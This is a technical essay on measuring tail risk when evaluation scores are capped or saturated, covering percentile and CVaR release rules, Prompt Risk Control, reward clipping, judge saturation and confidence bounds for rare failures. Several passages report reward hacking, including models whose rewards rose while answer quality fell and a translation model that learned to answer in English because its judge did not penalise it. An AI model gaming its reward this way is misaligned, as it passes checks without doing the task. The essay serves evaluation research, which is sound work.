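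A formula's estimates are less stable when there are few scores, which is also when using a formula is more tempting. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added noise to one model's inputs and ξ appeared to rise by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. A goodness-of-fit test on the pilot results had not detected a problem.

### A limit that no score can exceed

In example B, graders record every severity above 1 as 1. Suppose the developer requires the 99th percentile of severity to be at most 2. The latent 99th percentile is 2.33, so the developer should hold the model back. But no recorded score is above 1, so the model passes. Any model would pass under this rule, even one whose every answer was at the cap, so collecting more data can't correct the error.

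If the limit is set exactly at the cap, a rule that says "at most 1" also passes every model. If the rule says "below 1", a model fails when more than 1% of its answers are at the cap. This rule can reject models, but it limits the latent 99th percentile to 1 instead of the intended 2. A model with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.6 has a latent 99th percentile of 1.40, well below 2, but it would fail because 4.8% of its answers reach the cap.

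With a limit of 0.8, the cap would not affect the decision, because every answer above 0.8 counts as a breach whether its latent severity is 0.9 or 9. A developer can therefore use a percentile rule on a capped scale as long as the scale extends past the limit.

Smooth saturation causes a milder version of the problem. A logistic score can in principle exceed any limit below 1, but near the top a small grading error moves the effective limit on θ a long way. If a classifier's scores are all 0.005 too low, a limit of 0.50 is effectively 0.505, which is 0.02 units of θ higher. A limit of 0.99 is effectively 0.995, which is 0.70 units higher, about 35 times the shift.

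### Averaging before applying the limit

The mean score is generally not the score at the mean θ, and comparing two models by their means can give a different result from comparing them by their tails. The table compares example A with a second model whose θ has a lower mean and a wider spread.

| | Example A | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of θ | −2.2 | −2.6 |
| Standard deviation of θ | 1 | 1.6 |
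| Median score | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Mean score | 0.134 | 0.135 |
| 99th percentile of scores | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Share of scores above 0.45 | 2.3% | 6.7% |

The second model looks safer by its median score and almost identical by its mean, but it produces nearly three times as many answers above 0.45. A developer that releases any model with a mean score of at most 0.15 would release both. Zhou observes that almost every benchmark of language model safety or quality reports a mean, so someone who relies on published results will often have to compare models by their means.

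The bound only partly causes this mistake. The second model also has the lower mean and the higher 99th percentile on the θ scale, so a rule based on average θ would make the same mistake. The score function also makes the two mean scores nearly equal, which hides that the models differ at all.

Averaging scores before taking a tail quantile can also change the decision. Suppose a model answers each prompt 20 times, and each answer has a 5% chance of being harmful and scoring 1, and otherwise scores 0.02. The 99th percentile of the individual answers is 1. If the developer first averages the 20 scores for each prompt, the 99th percentile of the averages is only about 0.22, the average for a prompt with four harmful answers. With a limit of 0.45, the model fails if the rule uses individual answers and passes if it uses averages.

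The same thing happens when a developer averages over kinds of harm. An answer that scores 1 as a threat and 0 in five other categories averages 0.17. *Prompt Risk Control* avoids this in its chatbot experiment by taking the highest of Detoxify's six scores for each answer.

### When severity matters

The 99th percentile doesn't depend on how far above it the worst 1% of answers score. Suppose graders score 1,000 answers from each of two models on a scale with no upper limit, where higher scores are worse. Ranked from lowest to highest, the 990th score is 2 for both models, but the ten worst answers all score 3 for the first model and 30 for the second. A rule based on the 99th percentile treats the models as equal, while the conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average score of the worst 1%, is 3 for the first and 30 for the second.

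If the scale stopped at 5, the two CVaRs would be 3 and 5. With a release limit of 6, both models would pass, even though the second model's true CVaR is five times the limit. The 99th percentile would still be 2, so a scale that is good enough for a percentile rule can lead to the wrong decision under a CVaR rule.

If the cap c is at or above the quantile Q(p), the amount lost is

CVaR_p(X) − CVaR_p(min(X, c)) = E[max(X − c, 0)] / (1 − p)

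The numerator is the average amount by which answers exceed the cap, counting zero for those that don't. In the example, ten answers exceed it by 25 each, which averages 0.25 over all 1,000. Dividing by 0.01 gives the drop of 25. The drop is much smaller with a thin tail. If severity is standard normal and capped at 2.5, the 99th percentile stays at 2.33 and the CVaR falls from 2.67 to 2.46. But a developer can't tell from the capped scores which case applies.

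Smooth saturation has nearly the same effect. If the worst 1% of answers have a θ of 5 for one model and 10 for another, the models' CVaRs on the logistic scale are 0.993 and 1.000. A grader would have to be implausibly accurate to detect that difference.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* argues that quantiles often underestimate tail risk because they ignore values more extreme than the quantile itself. *SHARP* compares the safety of models mainly by CVaR because it reflects how severe the tail is as well as where it begins.

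However, CVaR depends on the distances between scores, so changing the scale can change which model has the higher CVaR. Suppose the ten worst answers of one model all score 4 for severity, while another model has five that score 2 and five that score 7. The second model has the higher CVaR, 4.5 against 4. If the graders had recorded the logarithm of the same severity, the first model would have the higher CVaR, 1.39 against 1.32. A percentile rule would give the same result on either scale. CVaR is therefore the better choice if the developer can justify the scale, for instance because the scores estimate actual damage. If the scores only put answers in order, a comparison of CVaRs depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

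### A bound that works for any distribution

Reading the percentile from the sorted scores avoids the error of the normal formula, but sampling error remains. Suppose a developer draws 299 prompts independently from the population of interest and scores one answer to each. The probability that a single score falls below the true 99th percentile is at most 0.99, so the probability that all 299 do is at most 0.99^299, or 4.95%. So with 95% confidence, the highest of the 299 scores is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. With 298 scores, the confidence is just under 95%.

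This argument holds for any score distribution, including skewed ones and ones with many scores exactly at the cap. It does require prompts drawn independently from the population the decision concerns, so ten rewordings of one question do not count as ten prompts.

The bound is conservative. In example A, the highest of 299 scores is typically about 0.65, while the true 99th percentile is 0.53. If the developer releases a model only when this bound is at most 0.45, the model in example A passes about once in a thousand tries. But a single score above 0.45 is enough to fail a model, so one that exceeds the limit on only 0.1% of prompts, a tenth of what the rule allows, would fail 26% of the time.

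A larger sample makes such failures less common. With 1,000 scores, the fifth-highest is a valid 95% bound, so the model can pass with up to four scores above the limit, while the simple percentile rule would allow ten. The model with an exceedance rate of 0.1% would now fail less than 1% of the time.

If the highest of the 299 scores equals the cap, however, the bound only puts the 99th percentile at or below the cap, which the developer knew before running the test, and the scores give no upper bound on θ. Even if only 0.1% of answers reach the cap, 26% of samples of that size will contain at least one that does. When the highest score is below the cap, the bound can be converted to θ by equivariance, so a bound of 0.65 on a logistic score means a bound of about 0.62 on θ.

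Coarse scales have a related problem that extra data can't solve. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) gives the example of a quantity that is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Its median is 1, but any sound upper bound on the median is 2, because no finite sample can prove that the share of 1s is at least half. On a severity scale from 1 to 5, a model with exactly 99% of its answers at 3 or lower would get an upper bound of at least 4 on its 99th percentile, however many answers the developer collected. CVaR has no such jump when the range of scores is limited, and its bound approaches the true value as the sample grows.

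*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) extends the sorted-score argument from one quantile to all of them at once. The method sets a lower bound, for each sorted score, on the share of the population at or below that score. Together these bounds form a curve that lies below the true cumulative distribution with a chosen confidence. A developer can use the curve to calculate upper bounds on the mean, any percentile, the CVaR or any other weighted average of quantiles, and can choose the measure after computing the curve.

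The method has no data above the highest observed score, so it places the remaining probability at the known maximum of the scale. After 1,000 scores, about 0.3% of the population could still be at the maximum without having appeared in the sample. In a CVaR over the worst 1%, that 0.3% has 30% of the weight. The method can therefore give a finite bound on CVaR only if the scale has a maximum. That maximum also hides how severe the worst answers are, so the guarantee covers only the bounded score.

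The statistical technique affects how much weight ends up at the maximum. In an object-recognition experiment with losses between 0 and 1, Snell and colleagues compared several ways of building the curve. For CVaR, a common general-purpose inequality gave a bound of 1.0, which holds for every possible model because no loss can exceed 1. A technique adapted to the upper tail gave 0.42, and the loss on separate test data was 0.21. For a single percentile, simply picking one sorted score gave the tightest bound, 0.166, compared with an actual value of 0.132.

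### Prompt Risk Control

*Prompt Risk Control* turns these bounds into a rule for choosing which system prompt to deploy. A system prompt is the standing instruction a developer puts before every user's message. The developer supplies a list of candidate prompts, a loss for each answer (usually between 0 and 1), a risk measure such as a percentile or CVaR, a limit on that risk and a confidence level. The method calculates an upper bound on each candidate's risk and keeps only the candidates whose bound is below the limit. At a confidence level of 95%, every remaining prompt satisfies the limit. The developer can then use the same data to pick the most helpful one. If no prompt remains, the developer has to improve the model before deploying it.

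In the main experiment, Flan-T5-XXL, an open model with 11.3 billion parameters, answered user requests from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. To pass, a prompt had to keep the 92.5th percentile of toxicity within a limit of 0.05, with 95% confidence. The bounds for the 20 candidate prompts were calculated from 3,500 requests, and a separate reward model scored helpfulness. On new test data, the prompt with the highest average helpfulness exceeded the toxicity limit, while the most helpful prompt that had passed stayed within it.

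The two prompts were nearly identical in style. Both asked for a "helpful chatbot", one to "be friendly" and the other to focus on "being kind". At the 92.5th percentile of toxicity, the model given the first prompt suggested using a bomb to sabotage a roller coaster. With the second prompt, it refused the same request. This comparison covers only one request and one older model.

This rule avoids most of the failures described above. It uses sorted toxicity scores, so their skew doesn't matter. Its limit of 0.05 is far below the maximum of 1, and it applies to individual answers. But limiting the 92.5th percentile leaves 7.5% of answers unrestricted, and their toxicity could be anything up to 1. The method can limit CVaR instead, although only on the bounded score. The guarantee also covers toxicity as Detoxify measures it, which isn't the same as harm, since one answer in the appendix politely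 offers to help with a poisoning.

A bound near the top of the scale can make the rule useless. *Prompt Risk Control* reports two attempts in its appendix with news summaries by LLaMA 2 7B. Their quality scores, which measure overlap with a reference summary, were only about 0.15 to 0.20, so the losses were about 0.80 to 0.85. The upper bounds on the tail were too close to 1 to be informative. The paper concludes that a model may need to be good enough before such a rule can be applied to it. Another possible reason is that a good summary can share few words with the reference, so even summaries without serious mistakes can have high losses.

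The guarantee also assumes that the test requests come from the same population as the requests after release. The method can relax this assumption by reweighting the scored data to resemble a new set of unscored requests. One experiment used 40,000 scored ordinary requests to bound the median toxicity of answers to nearly 39,000 deliberately harmful ones. Without reweighting, the bound was 0.00078, which failed because the actual median was slightly higher, at 0.00083. The reweighted bound of 0.0154 held, but it was almost 19 times the actual median. A median so close to zero is also of little use for judging an attack, since half of the answers lie above it.

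### Later methods

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* filters a model's answers instead of choosing a prompt. The model writes several answers to each test request, and both people and a machine score them. The method looks for the highest machine-score cut-off at which the worst human rating among the accepted answers still has an acceptable CVaR, allowing for sampling error. After release, the model generates answers until one scores below the cut-off, or declines to respond.

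The experiment used 10,000 prompts, 60% to set the cut-off and 40% to test it. Scores from the original Detoxify model stood in for human ratings. The method kept CVaR within the target for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of cases, and needed fewer attempts per answer than two versions with distribution-free bounds. The number of attempts fell as the machine's ranking of answers got closer to the simulated human ranking.

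The guarantee holds even if the machine scores are poor, so a saturated classifier would waste attempts or cause refusals but not break the guarantee. A cap on the human ratings is more serious, because the target is then the CVaR of the capped ratings. The proof also assumes that the ratings have a continuous distribution, which is false if the top rating has positive probability. The introduction describes control in finite samples, but the theorem for the most efficient version holds only as the number of prompts grows without limit. This is probably a minor concern with 6,000 prompts and the worst 10%, where about 600 cases lie in the tail, but the worst 1% would contain only about 60.

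*Performative Risk Control* (2025) covers cases where releasing a model changes the data it receives, as when users adapt to a filter. Its guarantees extend to percentiles and CVaR while the developer adjusts the cut-off in steps. This addresses a weakness of methods that assume a fixed population, but it doesn't recover the information about severity that is lost when scores are capped.

*READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a procedure for approving AI agents in companies, includes an optional rule on CVaR. To estimate the uncertainty, the rule uses bootstrapping: it draws many new samples from the observed results, recalculates the CVaR for each, and takes a high percentile of these values as the upper bound. If there are too few results for a precise bound, the procedure returns "insufficient evidence" and leaves the limit unchanged. This default is sensible because a CVaR over the worst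 1% of 1,000 runs depends on only ten of them.

A bootstrap can't produce a loss higher than the highest one observed, so it can miss rare, large losses. If 0.2% of runs cause the maximum loss, a sample of 1,000 runs has a 13.5% chance of including none of them, in which case the bootstrap gives them no weight. Snell and colleagues' method would still allow for them.

A cap can also make a bootstrap estimate look more precise than it is. If 30 of 1,000 answers have the top score of 5, almost every resample contains at least ten of them. The CVaR over the worst 1% is then 5 each time, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty. The data would easily pass the precision test in *READY or Not*, but the developer would still not know how severe those 30 answers were.

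## Bounded outputs of reward models, harm classifiers and model judges

Developers rely on automatic graders because people can't read every answer. A harm classifier estimates the probability that an answer is harmful, a reward model rates how good it is, and a model judge is a general-purpose language model that grades answers according to a prompt. Their scores are often bounded, and the bounds come from different steps in the calculation.

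### Where the limits come from

A harm classifier calculates a raw output, which can be any number, then applies the sigmoid (logistic) function to get a score between 0 and 1. This is smooth saturation, so different raw outputs get different scores in theory, but rounding can create an atom at the top by turning many high scores into 1. The number format bfloat16, which is common in language models, has no value between 0.996 and 1, so every raw output above about 6.2 gets a score of exactly 1. Logging scores to three decimals does the same to every raw output above 7.6.

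Developers train classifiers to separate two classes, so the raw outputs tend to be strongly negative for one class and strongly positive for the other. The sigmoid turns these into scores that form a U shape, with one cluster near 0 and another near 1. On ordinary requests the cluster near 0 is much larger, because most answers are harmless. Undoing the sigmoid recovers differences in the raw output, but these reflect how confident the classifier is that an answer is harmful, not how harmful the answer is. A plainly rude answer can score higher than disguised instructions for making a poison.

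A reward model usually has no sigmoid at the end, so its ratings have no fixed limits. Developers use the ratings as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give answers that earn high rewards. Some developers clip the rewards first, for example at 5, so that all higher rewards become 5 and form an atom there. The atom grows as training raises the rewards. If rewards before clipping are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5, 9% of them reach the cap when their mean is 3, and 75% do when their mean is 6.

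A judge that can return only 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 combines rounding with clipping. Each permitted value is an atom because it covers a range of θ, and the ranges for 0 and 1 are unbounded on one side. If such a judge rounded the scores in example A to the nearest permitted value, 60% of the answers would score 0, 35% would score 0.25, 4% would score 0.5, about 0.3% would score 0.75 and almost none would score 1. The 99th percentile would be 0.5, and a developer could set the release limit anywhere from 0.5 to 0.74 without changing any decisions.

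### How often scores reach the limit

In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured sigmoid saturation in judges that answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a response meets each criterion in a rubric. The judge's raw score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No", and the sigmoid function converts this score into a probability of "Yes". Across two judges and two datasets, between 57% and 94% of these probabilities were above 0.98 or below 0.02. A probability falls between those values only if the raw score is within 3.9 of zero, but on one dataset, the raw scores that Mistral-7B, the smaller judge, gave to met and unmet criteria were on average 22 apart.

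Even so, the saturation had little effect on ranking accuracy. Fan and colleagues averaged each response's scores over the criteria and counted how many groups of responses were ranked in exactly the right order. For Mistral-7B on the dataset where 94% of its probabilities were saturated, the raw scores ordered 75.3% of the groups correctly and the probabilities 74.6%. Rounding each probability to 0 or 1 reduced this to 31.4%. The average of the saturated probabilities is roughly the share of criteria met, plus tiny differences that break ties, and rounding removes those differences.

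Saturation matters more when the judge gets some criteria wrong and the better of two responses receives fewer "Yes" answers. Ranking responses by the probabilities orders at most 15% of such pairs correctly, and none for Mistral-7B on this dataset, because near-certain judgments all count almost equally.

Fan and colleagues propose clipping the raw scores instead. For each group of responses, their method splits the scores into a low and a high cluster and uses the medians of the two clusters as the floor and the cap. This puts about half of the scores at a limit, but the method still ordered 19% to 36% of the difficult pairs correctly. It also ordered more complete groups correctly than the raw scores or the probabilities did, with both judges on both datasets. The share of scores at a limit is therefore a poor measure of the damage. The position of the limit also matters. On one dataset,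 a fixed floor at zero cut the share of correctly ordered groups for the larger judge from 37.0% to 19.7%.

Model judges that give ratings often give the maximum score. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had two large language models rate translations from seven test sets, either one at a time or with all candidate translations of a sentence in the same prompt. The table shows the lowest and highest share of maximum scores across the test sets.

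| Judge | Rated one at a time | Rated as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 28% to 64% | 22% to 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19% to 47% | 3% to 13% |

Some of these maximum scores may be correct, since Yang and colleagues note that human ratings of randomly chosen translations also cluster near the top. But the judges ranked translations more accurately when they rated them as a group, so at least some of the tied translations probably differed in quality. Averaged over six ranking tests based on human ratings or human translations, Gemini-2.5-Pro ordered 56% of pairs correctly when it rated translations one at a time and 70% when it rated them as a group.

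Group ratings are less useful for a release decision because scores from different groups have no common scale. The best of four poor translations can get a high score, so comparing that score with a fixed limit would be meaningless.

### What lost variation does to training

Yang and colleagues wanted rewards for group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all the answers get the maximum reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If each translation independently had a 64% chance of getting the maximum, this would happen in 17% of groups of four. The real share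 would probably be higher, because an easy sentence tends to get four good translations.

Partial ties also lose information. If four answers have rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.75, their advantages are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. Training then reinforces the first three equally, even if one is much better than the other two.

Smooth saturation has a different effect because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences between rewards. Under the formula, two answers with rewards of 0.9990 and 0.9995 get advantages of −1 and +1, the same as two answers with rewards of 0.2 and 0.7. This preserves the training signal if the small difference is real, but amplifies the difference even if it is only grading noise.

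When Yang and colleagues trained a translation model with a judge that rated translations one at a time, the rewards rose quickly and levelled off near the maximum. When they trained a second model with a group judge, the rewards stayed below the maximum and kept varying. For translation from English into seven other languages, the first model ended with an average quality score of 8, compared with 84 for the second and 66 before reinforcement learning. The ceiling does not fully explain this gap, because the first model had learned to answer in English when it should have used another language, and its judge did not penalise this. From Chinese into English, where that shortcut offers no advantage, the two models scored almost the same (89.0 and 89.9), so a reward close to its ceiling did not prevent learning there.

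Individual criteria can also reach a ceiling before the total score does. In *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), judge scores for easy criteria such as fluency approached the maximum early in training, while scores for harder criteria stayed low. With fixed weights, a polished answer can earn a high reward even if it misses the user's main requirement. The method estimates the share P of the maximum score that good answers already reach on each criterion, and multiplies the criterion's weight by about (1 − P)². A criterion at 40% of the maximum gets a multiplier 36 times as large as one at 90%. *Focal Reward* raised average benchmark scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points over the best fixed weights across three models.

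### The case for bounded rewards

Limiting the reward can also protect against reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce answers that the reward model rates highly but that aren't good. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that the reward should have an upper limit and should rise quickly at first, then level off.

They argue that very high ratings often come from errors in the reward model. Their reward model picked the preferred answer in only about 70% of test pairs, so a model in training has many errors to exploit. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a training method, a second model called the critic predicts future rewards. They also argue that extreme rewards make this prediction harder, and that the critic's poor predictions then cause erratic updates.

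Fu and colleagues support this with a theorem that limits the variance of the total reward. At the discount factor they used, 0.999, that limit is one million, which is too high to be very reassuring. A simpler supporting argument is that a single final reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25.

One method subtracts the reward of a reference answer, usually one from the model before reinforcement learning, and applies the sigmoid to the difference. This gives the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new answer is better than the reference. At the start of training, the difference is near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. Once the new answer is rated 4 points higher than the reference, the slope is about one-fourteenth of its starting value, so raising the rating further adds little to the training reward.

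In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, on about 33,000 examples. Another language model then compared its answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning. When the rewards were unaltered, they kept rising while the answers got worse, and the final model won 0.1% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, after a correction for answer length. With the centred sigmoid, it won 70.8%. Capping rewards at 5 also reduced the decline in a separate comparison. But clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running mean gave a win rate of 0%, perhaps because the permitted range moved up along with the rewards.

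The benefit depends on the model and the training method. Training on unaltered rewards also collapsed for Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, but not for Qwen3-4B-Base. The sigmoid made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does little to improve the best model found during a training run. It mainly keeps quality high for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

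Fan and colleagues found that bounded rewards also helped under GRPO. Mistral-7B scored 43.3 on a writing benchmark before training, 45.8 after training on raw judge scores, 48.5 with the sigmoid and 52.2 with their clipping method. Here the bounds also stop an extreme score on one criterion from outweighing several others.

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that reward models distinguish too finely between answers. In one example, a popular reward model rated answers to a request to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019. It gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, although both had won titles, and −18.8 to Jack Sock, who had not. The paper proposes estimating the uncertainty of each rating by repeating it with random parts of the network switched off, then giving the same reward to answers whose ratings are too close to separate. On three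 benchmarks, models trained on these grouped rewards were never significantly worse than models trained on the original ones, and often much better.

Viswanathan and colleagues prove that grouping can remove false differences without losing real ones if rating errors are less than half the distance between quality levels. The Wimbledon ratings do not meet this condition, because a wrong answer outranks a right one. An appendix extends the comparison to normally distributed errors, which can be any size.

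This argument is compatible with the findings on translation. A cap helps training if the score differences it removes are mostly errors between equally good answers, but it removes a useful signal if the tied answers differ in quality.

### Why the same cap can spoil a release test

Suppose a developer subtracts a harm penalty from the reward during training and caps the penalty at 5. The cap stops a few extreme penalties from dominating the updates, and the worst answers still get the largest penalty. If the developer reuses the capped penalty as a release measure, a percentile rule with a limit below 5 gives the same decision as it would without the cap. However, the cap can hide a large difference in conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average penalty among the worst answers.

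A cap on high rewards leaves low rewards unchanged, so a developer can still tell very bad answers from moderately bad ones. A sigmoid compresses both high and low rewards. Under Fu and colleagues' method, an answer rated 5 points below the reference answer scores 0.007 and one rated 10 points below scores 0.00005. Because the score is relative to the reference, a harmful answer scores 0.5 if the reward model rates the reference equally low, which makes the score unsuitable for a fixed release limit.

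Removing the cap isn't enough to make a reward model a good release measure. In Fu and colleagues' run with unaltered rewards, the average reward rose as the win rate fell, so a developer who required a high average reward would have approved one of the worst models. For the release test, the developer should use a grader that wasn't used in training and whose scale extends past the release limit.

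### A limit on reliability

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) describes a limit that comes from disagreement between judges. Suppose one judge scores a model half a point too high on every question because it favors that model's style. Adding questions makes the average more precise but leaves it half a point too high. A second judge with different preferences can offset the error.

Anand measures reliability as the share of the variance in average scores that comes from real differences between systems, where a system is a model with a particular prompt setup. With a single judge and an unlimited number of questions, reliability approaches

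σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sj²)

Here σ_s² is the variance between systems and σ_sj² is the variance due to judges favouring particular systems. The number of questions does not appear in the formula, but averaging over several judges divides σ_sj² by the number of judges.

The study used nine judges, which scored answers from 0 to 5 and repeated each judgment three times. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, the limit for a single judge was 0.60, below the conventional target of 0.80. When Anand left out three judges, including a deliberately weak model and an outdated one, the limit rose to 0.798 on MT-Bench and was between 0.83 and 0.93 on the other three question sets. Based on all nine judges, Anand estimates that MT-Bench would need 25 judges to reach 0.80 with 30 questions. With unlimited questions, the formula gives three judges, so adding questions still helps when a panel has several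 judges.

Unlike a ceiling effect, this limit can occur when every score lies in the middle of the scale. If every judge gives every answer the maximum score of 5, the judges agree perfectly, but their scores don't show which system is better. High agreement between judges is therefore not evidence that the scale has enough room to distinguish systems. A longer scale or a harder test may solve the ceiling problem, while disagreement calls for more judges or clearer grading instructions.

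On matched material, MT-Bench's own grading instructions raised the reliability limit from 0.62 to 0.80. Those instructions include a scale from 1 to 10 and reference answers for some questions, so it isn't clear how much the longer scale contributed. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of rating each one, the limit rose to 0.986. No system won all or none of its comparisons, so saturation doesn't explain this result. But the result comes from only 11 systems, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Choosing the better of two answers also doesn't show that either is safe enough.

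Anand's measure covers only errors that change comparisons between systems, but a judge's general leniency also affects whether a model passes a fixed release limit. If a judge rates every system's harm half a point too low, the ranking stays the same but a dangerous model can pass. The confidence bounds based on 299 or 1,000 prompts do not include this error, because they account only for the choice of prompts and are calculated as if the judge's scores were correct.

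### What to log

Developers can check for these problems only if they keep the grader's output from before any sigmoid, clipping or rounding, with enough digits to preserve small differences. For a classifier this is the raw output, for a reward model the unclipped reward, and for a yes-or-no judge the log-probabilities of both answers. A judge that writes a rating has no unclipped value to save, but some providers let developers see the probability of each permitted rating. For example, two answers might both be rated 1, one with a probability of 55% for that rating and the other with 99%. Because these probabilities reflect the judge's confidence and not severity, developers should also have answers at the cap re-rated on a longer scale.

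The log should also include the share of scores exactly at the cap and at the floor, separately for each judge and kind of harm. For sigmoid scores, it should also include the shares above 0.98 and below 0.02, since few scores may be exactly 0 or 1. If more than 1% of the harm scores are at the cap, the 99th percentile is the cap.

Evaluators should also record repeated and missing judgments. In Anand's study, the service that ran the judges initially returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeated judgments, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand found this because the log included an identifier for each response. Some judges also returned empty output when the length limit was too low. If the evaluation software records empty output as a harm score of zero, it counts a grading failure as a harmless answer.

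## Estimating rare failures when the measured rate is at or near zero

Suppose a developer tests a model on 300 prompts, drawn independently from the requests it will receive after release, and finds no harmful answers. The measured failure rate is 0%, but the true rate could still be about 1%. If the true rate were 0.99%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials would be 5%, so 0.99% is the exact one-sided 95% upper bound.

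If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. A developer therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to get a bound of one in 10,000, and about three million to get a bound of one in a million. Such rates matter because a model that fails once in a million requests and answers a million requests a day will fail about once a day.

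The bound applies to whatever the trials sampled. One answer to each of 300 prompts gives a bound on the average failure rate across the population of prompts, while 300 answers to a single prompt give a bound only on the probability that this prompt elicits a failure. Both bounds cover only the failures that the grader catches. If the grader misses half of the harmful answers, no observed failures in 300 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

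### Intervals near 0% and 100%

The usual normal interval, also called the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed score. For a model that answers 98 of 100 questions correctly, it runs from 95.3% to 100.7%, although no score can exceed 100%. The lower end is also too high, so capping the interval at 100% would not be enough.

The Wald interval is symmetric, even though sampling error near 0% or 100% is not. If the true pass rate is 98%, a test of 100 questions can overstate it by at most two points but can understate it by four or more. The interval also takes its standard error from the observed score, so, as *Confidence Intervals Based on the Modified Chi-Squared Distribution* (2025) points out, an observed rate of exactly 0 or 1 gives an interval of zero width. After 300 trials without a failure, the Wald interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to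 0%, as if the test had ruled out failure.

If the true failure rate is 0.1%, 74% of tests with 300 trials contain no failures, and the interval misses the true rate in all of them. Its coverage, the share of samples in which the interval contains the true rate, is about 26% instead of the intended 95%. For samples of 20, *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) finds an average coverage of 85.1% across true rates, but coverage falls close to zero when the true rate is near 0% or 100%.

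The Wilson interval also uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate for the true rate instead of from the observed score. It includes every candidate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score. For 98 correct answers out of 100, the interval runs from 93.0% to 99.4%. The standard error is 2.6 points at a true rate of 93.0% but only 0.7 at 99.4%, so the interval extends much further below the observed score than above it. Its average coverage for samples of 20 is 95.3%, but *Construction of Confidence Intervals* (2018) notes that its coverage can be too low close to 0 and 1.

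The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the normal approximation by using exact binomial probabilities. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which concerns AI support for clinical decisions, gives the one-sided upper bound after k failures in n trials as the largest rate p for which

Pr(Bin(n, p) ≤ k) ≥ η

Here Bin(n, p) is the random number of failures in n trials at failure rate p, and η is the permitted chance of error. The bound is the highest failure rate at which the chance of seeing this few failures or fewer is at least η. With η = 5% and 300 trials, it is 0.99% after no failures and 1.6% after one. The two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, which gives 93.0% to 99.8% for the score of 98 out of 100 and an upper limit of 1.2% for no failures in 300.

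*Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) explains that the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bounds have at least the stated coverage at every true rate. Their coverage is usually higher than necessary, which makes the interval wider than necessary. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that statisticians often recommend the Wilson interval for general use. For release decisions, there is good reason to prefer Clopper-Pearson, because an upper bound that is too low can let a dangerous model pass, while one that is slightly too high only makes a safe model harder to approve.

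The guarantee applies to a single test whose size the developer fixed in advance. It no longer holds if the developer keeps testing until the bound looks good enough, or tries many versions and reports the best. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) addresses the second problem by dividing the permitted error among all the candidate prompts. With 20 candidates, zero failures in 300 trials gives an upper bound of 2.0% instead of 0.99%.

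### The floor under one answer per prompt

A test that takes one pass-or-fail answer per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate, but the scores for individual prompts have a floor effect. A prompt that elicits a failure 0.1% of the time scores 0 in 999 of 1,000 tests, almost as often as a prompt that elicits one once in a billion times.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how many failures this floor hides. The study gave five open models the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, without any jailbreak (trick wording meant to get round refusals). It counted an answer as harmful if an automatic judge scored it at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares one greedy answer per request, where the model always picks the most likely next piece of text, with 10,000 randomly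 sampled answers per request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the count rises from 5 requests to about 230. A request counts in the last column even if 9,999 of its 10,000 answers were harmless, so the increase does not mean that the model's answers are 46 times as harmful as the greedy test suggested. The share of requests counted this way can only rise as the evaluator takes more samples, and it approaches 100% for any model with elicitation probabilities above zero. Llama-3.2-1B has nearly reached that ceiling. The ranking of models also depends on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B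 at first, but to more after 1,000 samples each.

False alarms add up in the same way. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer after 10,000 samples each, even if the model never gave a harmful one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes. Showing that a judge's false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless answers with no false alarms, so the large number of samples makes the percentages in the last column look more certain than they are.

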